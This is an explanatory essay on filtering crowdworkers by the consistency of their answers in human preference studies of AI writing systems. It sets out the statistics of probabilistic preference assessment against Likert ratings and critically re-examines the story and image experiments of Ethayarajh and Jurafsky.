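# Filtering crowdworkers by the consistency of their answers, and what it does to estimates of preference

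## How annotators' answers become an estimate of what people prefer

A consistency filter excludes people from a study when their answers contradict each other. For example, a researcher might exclude someone who says there is an 80% chance that writer X is better than writer Y and a 70% chance that Y is better than X. These filters matter most in studies of taste, which have no answer key, so a careless answer can look just like an honest one. Computer scientists run many such studies because they still treat human judgment as the standard for how well an AI system writes or converses.

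Annotators judge the material, and many of them are crowdworkers, whom researchers hire for short tasks through an online platform. For years the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes from experience how employers, or "requesters", posted surveys, data collection and content moderation for approved workers, usually at low pay. A typical task paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), and requesters owed nothing until they accepted the work. Competitors such as Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor now recruit people for similar jobs. Prolific sets a minimum of £6 ($8) an hour and recommends £9 ($12), but participants receive a fixed sum per study. Someone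 who finishes in half the expected time earns twice as much per hour, which gives participants a reason to hurry. Researchers on Prolific can refuse payment for exceptionally fast work or failed attention checks, under specific conditions.

### One study from start to finish

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) ran a small study of which of several AI systems people think writes the best stories. Two of the systems, curie (here system X) and the smaller babbage (here system Y), were versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

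One hundred Mechanical Turk workers in the United States each received $5 for about 20 minutes of work. Each had completed at least 100 earlier tasks, with an approval rate above 98%. Every worker read five story prompts and, under each prompt, five short continuations, one from each of four GPT-3 models and one from a human. The writers were identified only by letters, and workers knew that some were machines but not which ones. Workers then estimated, on a scale of 0 to 100, the percentage chance that X is a better writer than Y. This estimate is the annotator's preference probability, and the protocol that collects and averages these estimates is called system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA).

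Ethayarajh and Jurafsky excluded ten people who said they were not native English speakers or who ignored the instructions and submitted more than once. The other 90 gave curie an average of 0.630. If annotators had been indifferent, the average would have been close to 0.5, and a t-test showed that chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that people prefer curie's stories to babbage's.

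The estimate of what people prefer comes from a narrow sample of 90 native English speakers who take paid tasks on one American website. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that English-speaking US residents may not represent everyone who uses such systems.

### The target quantity

A study's target quantity, which statisticians also call the estimand, is what the study tries to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, urges researchers to state it in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model. For the story study, the estimand might be stated as the average preference probability that adult English speakers in the United States would give after reading five stories from each system.

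Questions that sound alike can measure different things: some have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people think, while others are about what people prefer. Suppose ten annotators see two English translations of a clause in a French contract and are asked "which translation is correct?" If nine choose a translation that reverses the clause's meaning, they are wrong, and one bilingual lawyer would have been a better source than all of them. Now suppose ten annotators read two stories and are asked "which do people like better?" If six choose the first story and four the second, the estimate is that 60% of people prefer the first, and the four have made no mistake. A researcher who removed the four for disagreeing would wrongly report 100%.

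Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, collected both personal opinions and guideline-based judgements by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its members agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and agreed 94% of the time. The third group answered the second question with only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The wording of the question therefore made little difference by itself, and annotators without full guidelines seem to have kept reporting their own views. Disagreement in the guided group points to a fault in the guidelines or in how someone applied them, whereas much of the disagreement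 in the group that gave personal opinions may be the real difference of opinion that the question was meant to measure.

An estimate of how good people find a model must also specify which people, because rankings can differ between groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK held conversations with pairs of AI models, drawn from a set of 28, and chose between them. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

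### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is error in one direction. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) define it in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* as systematic, nonrandom error. Variance is scatter, which makes some answers too high and others too low.

Take a population whose true average preference probability for X is 0.60. Individual answers spread around that figure, and the standard deviation measures the spread, roughly as the typical distance of one answer from the average. Let it be 0.2. (The variance is its square, 0.04.) The average of many answers also shifts from one study to the next, though by much less, because high and low answers partly cancel. The typical size of that shift is the standard error. For *n* people who answer independently,

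standard error = standard deviation / √*n*.

The standard error is 0.2/10 = 0.02 with 100 people and 0.2/5 = 0.04 with 25, so halving it takes four times as many people. About 95% of studies give an estimate within two standard errors of the true average. If that average is 0.60, a study of 100 people would usually give an estimate between 0.56 and 0.64, and a study of 25 between 0.52 and 0.68.

Statistical significance depends on the spread of the answers as much as on their number. In the story study, the same 90 people compared davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, with curie, and ada, the smallest, with the human writer. Davinci's average against curie was 0.575, which is 0.075 from indifference (0.5), and the difference was significant at the 1% level. Ada's average against the human writer was 0.420, which is slightly further from indifference at 0.080, but the difference was significant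 only at the 10% level. The answers about ada and the human writer must therefore have been more widely scattered.

Adding annotators does not remove bias. Suppose that one annotator in five types 100 without reading anything. As the number of annotators grows, the average then approaches 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.68. With 10,000 annotators the standard error would be about 0.002, but the estimate would still be about 0.08 too high. If the same fifth typed 50 instead, the average would approach 0.58, and X would look slightly less popular than it is.

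### Four sources of an odd answer

Carelessness is only one reason an answer may look strange. Suppose nearly everyone in the story study puts the chance that X is the better writer between 50% and 85%, and one annotator puts it at 20%.

An annotator who types 20 when asked for the "% chance that X is better" may disagree with most readers. Perhaps X's stories are more elaborate, and most readers enjoy that but this one does not. The answer may also be imprecise, if the annotator leans very slightly towards Y, isn't sure what number fits a slight lean, and might have typed 45 on another day. Or the annotator may have misunderstood the question. Someone who reads it as "how much better is X?" could type 20 to mean that X is a fifth better, which is a vote for X. Someone who mixes up the letters types 20 and means 80. Finally, the annotator may be insincere and have typed a number without looking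 at the stories, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had put on a separate web page from the questions. Insincere answers can also come from a machine. According to The Next Web, a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models to complete their tasks.

An answer of 20 can reflect dissent, imprecision, misunderstanding or insincerity. The researcher can't tell which from the number alone, but each affects the average differently. A dissenting answer belongs in the average because the dissenter is part of the population. Imprecision adds variance but no bias if people err upwards as often as downwards, so a larger sample reduces its effect. Misunderstanding can bias the result when many people misread the question in the same way. An insincere answer carries no information about the stories and pulls the average towards whatever number insincere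 annotators tend to type.

Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, describes a 2023 list that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The researchers who made that list found that subjectivity dominated when people labeled offensive language. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) treats unclear instructions as a separate source and notes that raters often cannot ask the requester in real time what a question means. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and identity. By identity they mean that the answer comes from the wrong kind of respondent, as when an AI system answers a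 question about human preferences. Such an answer may look reasonable but be useless for measuring those preferences.

Harvey and colleagues argue that whether to exclude annotators depends on the source of the problem. Exclusion makes sense for error and for the wrong kind of respondent, but it does not help with ambiguity, because new annotators will find the same sentence unclear. They cite earlier research on annotation managers who mistook widespread disagreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the task was probably unclear. Their interviewees mostly attributed errors to tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging a text by its keywords, and less to cheating. Insincerity also varies within one session, as when a person reads the first three stories carefully and skims the rest.

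A rule that removes insincere annotators reduces bias, but it also shrinks the sample, which increases the standard error, and it may remove some kinds of sincere people more often than others. If older annotators failed a check more often than younger ones, the estimate would shift towards younger people's preferences. In the data of Petrova and colleagues, a shift like this could move a model several places in the ranking. Some selection also happens before anyone answers. Prolific tells researchers that low-paid studies tend to attract a narrower range of its participants.

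### Known-answer questions, and why taste has none

In factual tasks, a good way to catch careless workers is to mix in questions whose answers the researchers already know. In *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) call these "gold HITs" and describe them as a common way to measure workers' performance in industry. HIT stands for Human Intelligence Task, Mechanical Turk's term for a task. Experts usually label a small part of the material beforehand, and each worker then gets some of those items without knowing which they are.

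Suppose workers must name the animal in each photograph from four options, and five of the photographs have known answers. A worker who clicks at random gets at least four of the five right about 1.6% of the time, while a careful worker who is right 95% of the time does so about 98% of the time. A pass mark of four therefore separates the two almost completely. Klie and colleagues list options for handling workers who fail, such as retraining them, returning their work or removing them. The known items must resemble the rest of the material, as people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues pointed out, or the check will miss the mistakes that matter. Requirements about a worker's past record, like the 98% approval rate in the story study, are less effective. Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between such requirements and the quality of the work.

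No expert can write an answer key for "which story do you like better?" In *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings*, Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues place tasks on a line from purely objective, with one right answer, to purely subjective, such as naming a favorite color. The more subjective a task is, the more answers are plausible, and the harder it is to notice that someone is not making an honest effort. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list this difficulty as a limitation of their own protocol.

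One way to check workers on a subjective task is to attach a factual one. Alonso, Marshall and Najork (2014) added small subtasks to a subjective labelling job and used them to judge how well each worker was doing. They modelled the subtasks on the Captcha puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. A correct answer is evidence that the worker paid attention to the subtask, but the worker may still have given no thought to the subjective question.

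Researchers can also use an agreement filter, which treats the majority's answers as the missing key and excludes annotators who differ too much from them. The researchers in the story study warned workers that they could lose their pay for answers "unusually different from other survey respondents". Differing from the majority is often a fair sign of error when the question is factual, but when researchers want to measure the spread of opinion in a population, the filter is most likely to exclude people with minority views. It also gives workers who know about it a reason to guess what others will say. Nguyen and colleagues note that survey designers in marketing and psychology often check each person's answers against their own other answers instead, so someone can disagree with everybody else and still pass.

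## Asking for the probability that one system is better

To check whether a person's answers are consistent, a researcher has to ask questions whose answers should fit together. Preference probabilities should fit together in this way, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed them because they thought that averaging people's ratings, the usual way of comparing systems, could rank the systems in the wrong order.

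Researchers usually compare systems using Likert ratings, which are scores on a short whole-number scale, typically 1 to 5. Annotators rate some of each system's outputs, and the system with the highest average is judged the best. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of research on systems that write text, counted 22 papers that used Likert scales and 10 that compared two systems' outputs directly.

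### What an average of ratings assumes

Averaging ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though an annotator may require much more improvement for the second step. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the numbers only label ordered categories, so 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would hold the same information. The choice of labels can change which system has the higher average. Suppose one system receives two 3s and another a 2 and a 4, so that both average 3. With Syiem and Velloso's labels, the first averages 7 and the second 9. With the labels 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, the first averages 7 and the second 5.

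Annotators who rate in whole numbers also have to round. Suppose an annotator has a finer sense of how good each story is (economists would call this the story's utility) and rounds up to the next whole number. Every story by system X has a utility of 3.0 and gets a 3. Half of system Y's stories have a utility of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have a utility of 3.1 and get a 4. X's stories are better on average (3.0 against 2.6), but Y has the higher average rating (3.5 against 3). This error is a bias, so adding more annotators would not remove it.

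Rounding to the nearest whole number would put these two systems in the right order but reverse others. If X's stories always have a utility of 3.4 and Y's have 2.6 or 3.6 equally often, X has the higher mean before rounding (3.4 to 3.1), but Y has the higher mean after it (3.5 to 3). Such reversals happen when utilities bunch just above or below a rounding point. When utilities are spread evenly along the scale, most of the rounding errors cancel.

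It is hard to tell from the ratings whether a reversal has happened. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend comparing averages only if one set of ratings dominates the other, meaning that for every point on the scale, at least as many of its ratings are at or above that point. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad. The students' average is higher, at 3.62 against 2.75, but 30 Marines and only 20 students answer "always", so neither group's ratings dominate. The test catches cases like this, but it would miss the first rounding example, where Y is worse even though its ratings never fall below X's. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, conclude that no analysis that treats ratings as evenly spaced can reliably reveal these problems.

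Even perfect ratings of single stories might not show which system a reader prefers. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, one reader may favor the system that wins most head-to-head comparisons, while another compares each system's worst story. Some readers' preferences don't match any average of ratings. For example, a reader might prefer a system that always writes a good story to one that writes a brilliant story 80% of the time and nonsense otherwise. If both systems then develop a fault that replaces three stories in four with nonsense, the first writes a good story 25% of the time and the second a brilliant one 20% of the time. The reader may well switch to the second, since both usually fail anyway. If nonsense has a utility of 0, the first choice means that a good story is worth more than 0.8 of a brilliant one, and the second means that it is worth less, so no rating of the stories can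 fit both choices. Economists call this a form of the Allais paradox. It violates the rule that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which one a person prefers.

Averaging over people adds another difficulty. Boutilier (2003) showed that when utilities vary and a decision rests on their average, the decision depends on how each utility function is represented. Suppose two annotators give X a 4 and Y a 3, and a third gives X a 1 and Y a 5. Y has the higher average, 3.67 to 3, although two of the three prefer X. The third annotator may care more about the difference, or may use more of the scale. Averaging makes sense if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same scores, because the ends of the scale then mean the same to everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that open-ended tasks like storytelling can't meet this condition.

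Other researchers would keep the ratings and change the statistics. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend ordinal models, which assume that each rating reflects a continuous sense of quality and estimate the thresholds between one rating and the next. The steps between ratings can then differ in size, and the model can allow for annotators who are generous or strict. Howcroft and Rieser simulated experiments using settings from six sets of human ratings. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference than a model that assumed equal steps, and it did about as well with 50 texts as the other model did with 100.

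Few researchers have taken this advice. In a sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found ten analyses that used ordinal models of this kind and 84 t-tests, which assume equal steps. They report a continuing dispute about scales that combine answers to several questions, but broad agreement that researchers shouldn't treat single ratings as evenly spaced. Ordinal models solve the problem of unequal steps, but they can't recover detail lost to rounding or determine how a reader should weigh a system's best stories against its worst.

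### How SPA works

System-level probabilistic assessment leaves that weighing to the annotator. The researcher recruits annotators who represent the population of interest, lets each take part only once, and draws *m* prompts. Every annotator reads *m* outputs from each system, one per prompt. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest using the same prompts for both systems so that annotators can compare outputs written for the same prompt. Annotators remain unsure which system they prefer if *m* is too small, but the study becomes slow and expensive if it is too large. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky chose five for the story study.

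The annotator then gives a preference probability for X over Y. In an optional step, the researcher also asks the question the other way round and drops people whose two answers add up to too much. Finally the researcher averages the answers and uses a t-test to compare the average with 0.5:

*t* = (average − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √*n*).

With 100 annotators, an average of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.03 and *t* is 2.0, which is just enough for significance at the 5% level. A researcher who tests several pairs has more chances of a false alarm and needs stronger evidence for each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which for five tests multiplies the smallest *p* value by five, the next by four, and so on. (A *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.)

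SPA estimates how likely people are to prefer one system to another, but not how much better they think it is, so a company could not use it to decide whether an improvement justifies a higher cost. There is also no simple way to combine separate probabilities for coherence, grammar and accuracy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky advise also asking for an overall preference.

### The two assumptions

SPA's first assumption is that stated preferences are unbiased. If an annotator's true preference probability is 0.70, the answer may be 0.60 or 0.80 on a given day, but the errors must average to zero. This can't be strictly true at the ends of the scale. Someone who is certain that X is better has a true value of 1, so any error must be downward. Noise therefore tends to make strong preferences look weaker than they are.

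The second assumption is complementarity, which means that the chance that X is better and the chance that Y is better add up to 1, and an annotator who is indifferent gives each 0.5. Ties can violate this assumption. The instructions in the story study were to enter 0% if "totally certain that A is no better than E". Someone who was sure that the two were equally good could enter 0% in both directions, and the answers would add up to 0. The same instructions reserved 50% for people with "absolutely no idea which is better", but SPA also requires 50% from people who have read enough to be sure of a tie. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which puts a similar question to AI models about pairs of single responses, defines 0.5 as similar quality instead.

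### What "the chance that X is better" might mean

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the probability to mean an annotator's confidence after limited reading. In their model, an annotator starts at 0.5, may move to 0.7 after some stories, and would end at 0 or 1 after reading without limit. They told annotators in the instructions that they did not expect anyone to be as certain after five samples as after 5,000.

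An annotator could easily interpret the question differently. For example, a reader might be sure that she prefers X overall, think that X's next story has a 60% chance of beating Y's, and expect 45% of other readers to share her preference. She could honestly answer 100, 60 or 45, but SPA requires the first answer.

Even if everyone understands the question as intended, the average combines how many people prefer X with how sure they are. Suppose 60% of a population lean towards X and answer 70, and the other 40% lean towards Y and answer 30. The average is 0.54, the same as if everyone leaned slightly towards X and answered 54. The average can also go against the majority. If 40% of people answer 95 and 60% answer 40, it is 0.62, although most people lean towards Y. Curie's 0.630 against babbage therefore does not mean that 63% of readers preferred curie. The average also depends on *m*,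 because people become more certain as they read, so a full definition of the target quantity has to include how much each person reads.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider preference probabilities comparable across people because they all lie between 0 and 1. The scale has an advantage over a Likert scale because 0, 50 and 100 have stated meanings, but between those points one person's 70 may express the same confidence as another's 90. Practice might reduce such differences. The 2026 study *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* gave 328 Prolific participants five practice examples with feedback before asking them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely various statements were. For the story study, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe only written instructions.

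Some annotators may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues this about routine material such as greetings and simple factual answers. Its analysis of PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI responses, found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. SPA gives people without a preference a suitable answer, 50, but they may still choose another number.

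### The story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested SPA against Likert ratings in the story study, using the same 90 annotators for both. The four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Newer models have replaced them, and OpenAI announced it would retire them on January 4, 2024, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

The annotators gave preference probabilities for five pairs of writers, then rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did not use the complementarity check here, because they wanted to see how SPA performed with little filtering.

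To score the two methods, the researchers needed to know what people really preferred. They reasoned that larger GPT-3 models write more coherent and creative text, so readers should prefer each model to the next smaller one. In a 2021 study, people could tell human text from text by GPT-2, an older model not much smaller than ada, but not from text by davinci. From this the researchers inferred that readers should prefer the human to ada and be indifferent between the human and davinci. For each pair, the table gives SPA's average for the first writer, and the first writer's average rating minus the second's.

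| Pair | Expected result | SPA average | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | human preferred | 0.420 (significant at 10%) | −0.822 (significant at 1%) |
| babbage and ada | babbage preferred | 0.688 (significant at 1%) | 0.644 (significant at 1%) |
| curie and babbage | curie preferred | 0.630 (significant at 1%) | 0.322 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci preferred | 0.575 (significant at 1%) | 0.244 (not significant) |
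| human and davinci | no preference | 0.544 (not significant) | −0.389 (significant at 10%) |

By this count, SPA recovered all five expected preferences, while the ratings recovered only two. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concluded that the ratings did not represent the annotators' preferences.

### How much the experiment shows

The score of five to two depends heavily on the 10% significance level. At the more common 5% level, SPA no longer shows the expected preference for the human over ada, and the ratings no longer show an unexpected preference for davinci over the human, so the score becomes four to three. The ratings also had the expected direction in all four pairs where Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected a preference, but in two of those pairs the difference was not significant.

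SPA's success with the human and davinci was a failure to find a difference, which is weaker evidence than finding one. The average, 0.544, did not differ significantly from 0.5 at the 10% level, so its 90% confidence interval includes 0.5 and, being symmetric, reaches at least 0.588. The data therefore can't exclude a preference for the human as strong as the one for davinci over curie, 0.575, which counted as a real preference. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, explain that researchers who want to show that two things are practically equal should first decide how small a difference is negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

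It is also doubtful that readers should have been indifferent. The 2021 study asked people whether a person or a machine had written a text, and someone can fail at that task and still like one text better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw this distinction themselves when they discuss such tests. They also cut the human stories to the length of the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, so some may have lacked an ending. If readers preferred a complete story by davinci to an unfinished one by a person, the ratings were right.

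Each preference probability drew on five stories per writer, and each rating on one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted the same number of answers for both methods and thought that 25 ratings would be too much work for each annotator. But a single story is a poor guide to a writer, and the chance choice of story makes the differences in ratings more variable. If all the variation came from the stories, averaging five ratings per writer would divide the standard error by √5, or about 2.2. A *t* of 1.5, which is not significant, would then rise to about 3.4, which is. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the variation comes from differences between readers. The t-tests also treated the steps on the rating scale as equal, an assumption that made real differences harder to detect in Howcroft and Rieser's simulations.

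Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject the explanation that the ratings were merely imprecise. They calculated that if the true differences were as large as the ones they observed, all their tests, for both methods, would almost always detect them at the 0.1% significance level (a power of about 1).

The calculation is hard to reconcile with the results. Hoenig and Heisey show that the *p* value completely determines this kind of power, which they call observed power. If a result falls exactly on the threshold for significance and the true difference equals the observed one, a repeat of the study would land above the threshold about half the time. Observed power is then about 50%, and it is normally lower for results that fall short of the threshold. To have even 50% power at the 0.1% level, a test needs a *p* value of about 0.001. Correcting for five tests could raise that to 0.005 at most, which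 is still significant at the 1% level. Two of the differences in ratings were not significant even at the 10% level, so their observed power must have been well under 50%. The same applies to SPA's comparison of the human with davinci. For scale, a result with an uncorrected *p* value of 0.05 has an observed power of about 9% at the 0.1% level. Imprecise ratings therefore remain a plausible explanation for the missing preferences, and the experiment can't show that the ratings were distorted.

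The wording of the questions may have helped SPA. In all three comparisons between GPT-3 models, the question named the larger model first, so the expected answer was above 50. Anyone who tended to type high numbers, whether from carelessness or from a reluctance to call a writer worse, would have added to SPA's apparent success. This habit could explain an oddity in the averages. If readers like the human at least as much as davinci, and davinci more than babbage, they should prefer the human to ada at least as strongly as they prefer babbage to ada. But the average in favor of babbage was 0.688, and the average in favor of the human was only 0.580. The comparison of ada with the human was the only one with an expected answer below 50, so a habit of typing high numbers would have weakened the result for the human and strengthened the one for babbage. The cut stories or chance might also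 have contributed, so the averages don't prove that the habit affected the results. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky could have tested this by asking half the annotators each question in reverse. They did ask for both directions in a second experiment, about images.

### Comparison since 2022

The evidence for SPA appears to come only from the original paper, with no replication, later application or published criticism. The broader idea that people judge better when they compare has more support. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators evaluated outputs whose order of quality was already known, either by comparing two of them or by scoring each against a list of criteria. Comparisons identified the better output more reliably and took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for scoring. With scoring, an excellent output and a mediocre one could earn the same points on a criterion, much as rounding can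 give two stories of different quality the same rating.

Machine translation has a longer and more mixed record. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a 2007 study found that annotators took more time and agreed less when they gave Likert scores than when they ranked translations. The field's main annual competition used rankings until 2016, when its organizers tried ratings from 0 to 100. The ratings put the systems in much the same order as the rankings had, and the competition adopted them the following year. So ratings on a fine scale can work well, at least for a task where people broadly agree on what a perfect output would be. But *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) makes a new case for showing translations side by side, and estimates that ranking them this way costs about a third less than having annotators mark and classify each error.

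These studies compare single outputs, while SPA asks about whole systems. A fairer test of SPA would collect ratings of every story each person reads, analyze them with an ordinal model, and vary which system the question names first.

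## Checking that two stated probabilities add up to one

SPA's optional step is to ask each annotator for both the chance that X is better than Y and the chance that Y is better than X. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110% for even one pair. They set the limit at 110% instead of 100% to allow for imprecise answers, and they describe the step as a way to filter out people with a poor understanding of probability.

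The rule limits only how far the sum can exceed 1. Someone who answers 80 and 70 fails with a sum of 1.5, while someone who answers 30 and 10 passes with a sum of 0.4, although 0.4 is further from 1. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain the margin but not why low sums are acceptable. One possible reason is that a rule against low sums would exclude people who followed the story study's instructions and entered 0 twice for a tie.

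An annotator who gives X a 20 when most people give it a 70 can still pass the check by giving Y an 80, so the check doesn't penalize unusual taste the way an agreement filter does.

### Who passes

If someone always types the same number, that number determines whether they pass. Someone who always types 50 has sums of 1.0 and passes, as does someone who always types 0, whose sums are 0. The highest fixed answer that passes is 55, which gives sums of 1.1. Someone who always types 60 has sums of 1.2 and fails on the first pair.

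If someone types numbers at random, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, their two answers, written as probabilities, are a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The points that fail the check, those with sums above 1.1, fill a corner triangle whose two short sides are 0.9 long, so its area is 0.9²/2 = 0.405. The chance of passing one pair is therefore 1 − 0.405 = 0.595, and the chance of passing four in a row is 0.595⁴, or about 0.125.

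Sincere annotators can fail this check too. Suppose an annotator's true preference probabilities are 0.60 for X and 0.40 for Y, and each answer has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. About two-thirds of their answers for X would fall between 0.50 and 0.70, so they aren't especially careless. The error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or 0.141, so the limit of 1.1 is about 0.71 standard deviations above the expected sum. The annotator therefore passes one pair with probability 0.76 and all four with probability 0.33, which means the filter would exclude about two in three such annotators. If the standard deviation of each error is 0.05 instead, the probability of passing is 0.92 for one pair and 0.72 for all four.

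The rule gets stricter as the number of pairs grows. Five systems make ten pairs, and an annotator who answers about all ten passes with probability 0.06 if errors are 0.10, or 0.44 if they are 0.05. Adding systems to a study therefore excludes more sincere people unless the limit also rises.

People with strong opinions pass more easily because the ends of the scale limit their errors. If answers have errors of 0.10 but cannot go below 0% or above 100%, someone who is certain that X is better passes one pair with probability 0.89 and all four with probability 0.63. That is nearly twice the rate for an equally careful person with a milder preference.

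These figures assume the two errors are independent. If the questions appear next to each other, an annotator can subtract the first answer from 100 and pass every time, however imprecise the first answer was. An insincere annotator who understands percentages can do the same, typing 70 and 30 without looking at anything. Placing the questions far apart makes the subtraction harder, but sincere annotators then have to form the judgment twice, which probably makes their errors more independent and their failures more common.

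### How the filter lowers the remaining answers

Even when everyone is sincere, the filter shifts the average. It removes people whose errors happened to be high and keeps those whose errors happened to be low. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the sum's error and *c* the distance from 1 to the limit, measured in units of *s*. The average error in the sums that pass is

−*s* × φ(*c*) / Φ(*c*),

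where φ(*c*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *c* and Φ(*c*) is the area to its left. With errors of 0.10 per answer, this is −0.141 × 0.311 / 0.760, or about −0.058. The two answers share the shift equally, so each is about 0.029 too low on average. An annotator with true answers of 0.60 and 0.40 gives averages of about 0.571 and 0.371 on the occasions when the sum passes. With errors of 0.05, the shift is only about 0.006.

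A shift of 0.029 can matter when two systems are close. It would have hidden more than a third of davinci's lead over curie in the story study.

Random typists have a larger effect. Their answers average 50 before filtering, but the answers of those who pass average about 36, because passing requires low numbers. If the researcher analyzes only the question about X or only the question about Y, these people make that option look less popular than it is.

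A researcher who has both answers can largely remove this bias by averaging the answer about X with 100 minus the answer about Y. In the example above, this gives (0.571 + 0.629)/2 = 0.600, the true value. The shifts cancel because the filter lowers both answers equally. Averaging also reduces independent errors from 0.10 to about 0.07. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky analyze the two directions separately, so each of their averages could contain the shift.

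### A two-sided rule

A rule that also excludes low sums would avoid the downward shift, because errors in both directions would lead to exclusion equally often. The table shows the probability of passing on all four pairs under the published rule and three two-sided rules.

| Annotator | Sum at most 1.1 | Sum 0.9 to 1.1 | Sum 0.8 to 1.2 | Sum 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types at random | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 32% |
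| Sincere, errors of 0.05 | 72% | 50% | 98% | over 99% |
| Sincere, errors of 0.10 | 33% | 7% | 50% | over 99% |
| Always types 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always types 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always types 60 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Applying the 0.1 margin on both sides removes nearly all random typists, but it also removes most sincere people with errors of 0.10. A margin of 0.2 keeps more sincere people and fewer random typists than the published rule does. A margin of 0.5 catches about two-thirds of the random typists and excludes almost nobody for imprecision.

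The wider two-sided rules let through people who always type 60, and all two-sided rules exclude an annotator who reports a tie as two zeros. Telling annotators to enter 50 when two systems are equally good could solve the second problem. No rule based on the sum can catch someone who always types 50, or who types 70 and 30 without reading.

### The image experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried the check in 2022 on DALL-E, an early OpenAI system that produced images from written descriptions. They took 15 descriptions from DALL-E's website and shuffled the words of each to make a second version, so "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". DALL-E produced four images from each version. Annotators judged the images on how interesting, coherent and relevant to the original description they were, so they should have preferred the images from the unshuffled text.

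The 60 annotators were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who each received $3 for about ten minutes of work. Each annotator compared the same two image sources four times, based on one, two, four and eight descriptions, with one image from each source per description. They answered a question in each direction for every comparison, making eight questions. The researchers labelled the sources A to H, as if eight systems had produced the images, because annotators could otherwise have used images from one comparison in judging another.

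Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first applied the story study's two exclusion rules, on native language and repeat submissions. They then excluded anyone who failed the complementarity check on any of the four pairs. This left 29 of the 60 annotators. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do not report how many people the check alone removed. In the story study, the first two rules excluded one person in ten. If those rules excluded the same share here, the check removed about 25 of the remaining 54.

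A loss of this size could occur even if every annotator were sincere. If sincere people made independent errors of 0.07 per answer, about 51% of them would pass all four pairs, close to the 48% who stayed in the study. A large group of careless people could equally have caused the loss. Individual sums would help to decide between these explanations, because honest imprecision should produce many failures just above 1.1, while random typing should produce some close to 2.

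On average, annotators preferred the images from unshuffled text both before and after filtering. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that filtering had two benefits. It made the effects larger, because the remaining annotators were more certain of their preferences, and it made the two directions nearly symmetrical, with the average answer about one source close to 100 minus the average answer about the other. They conclude that the filter was successful and recommend it to other researchers.

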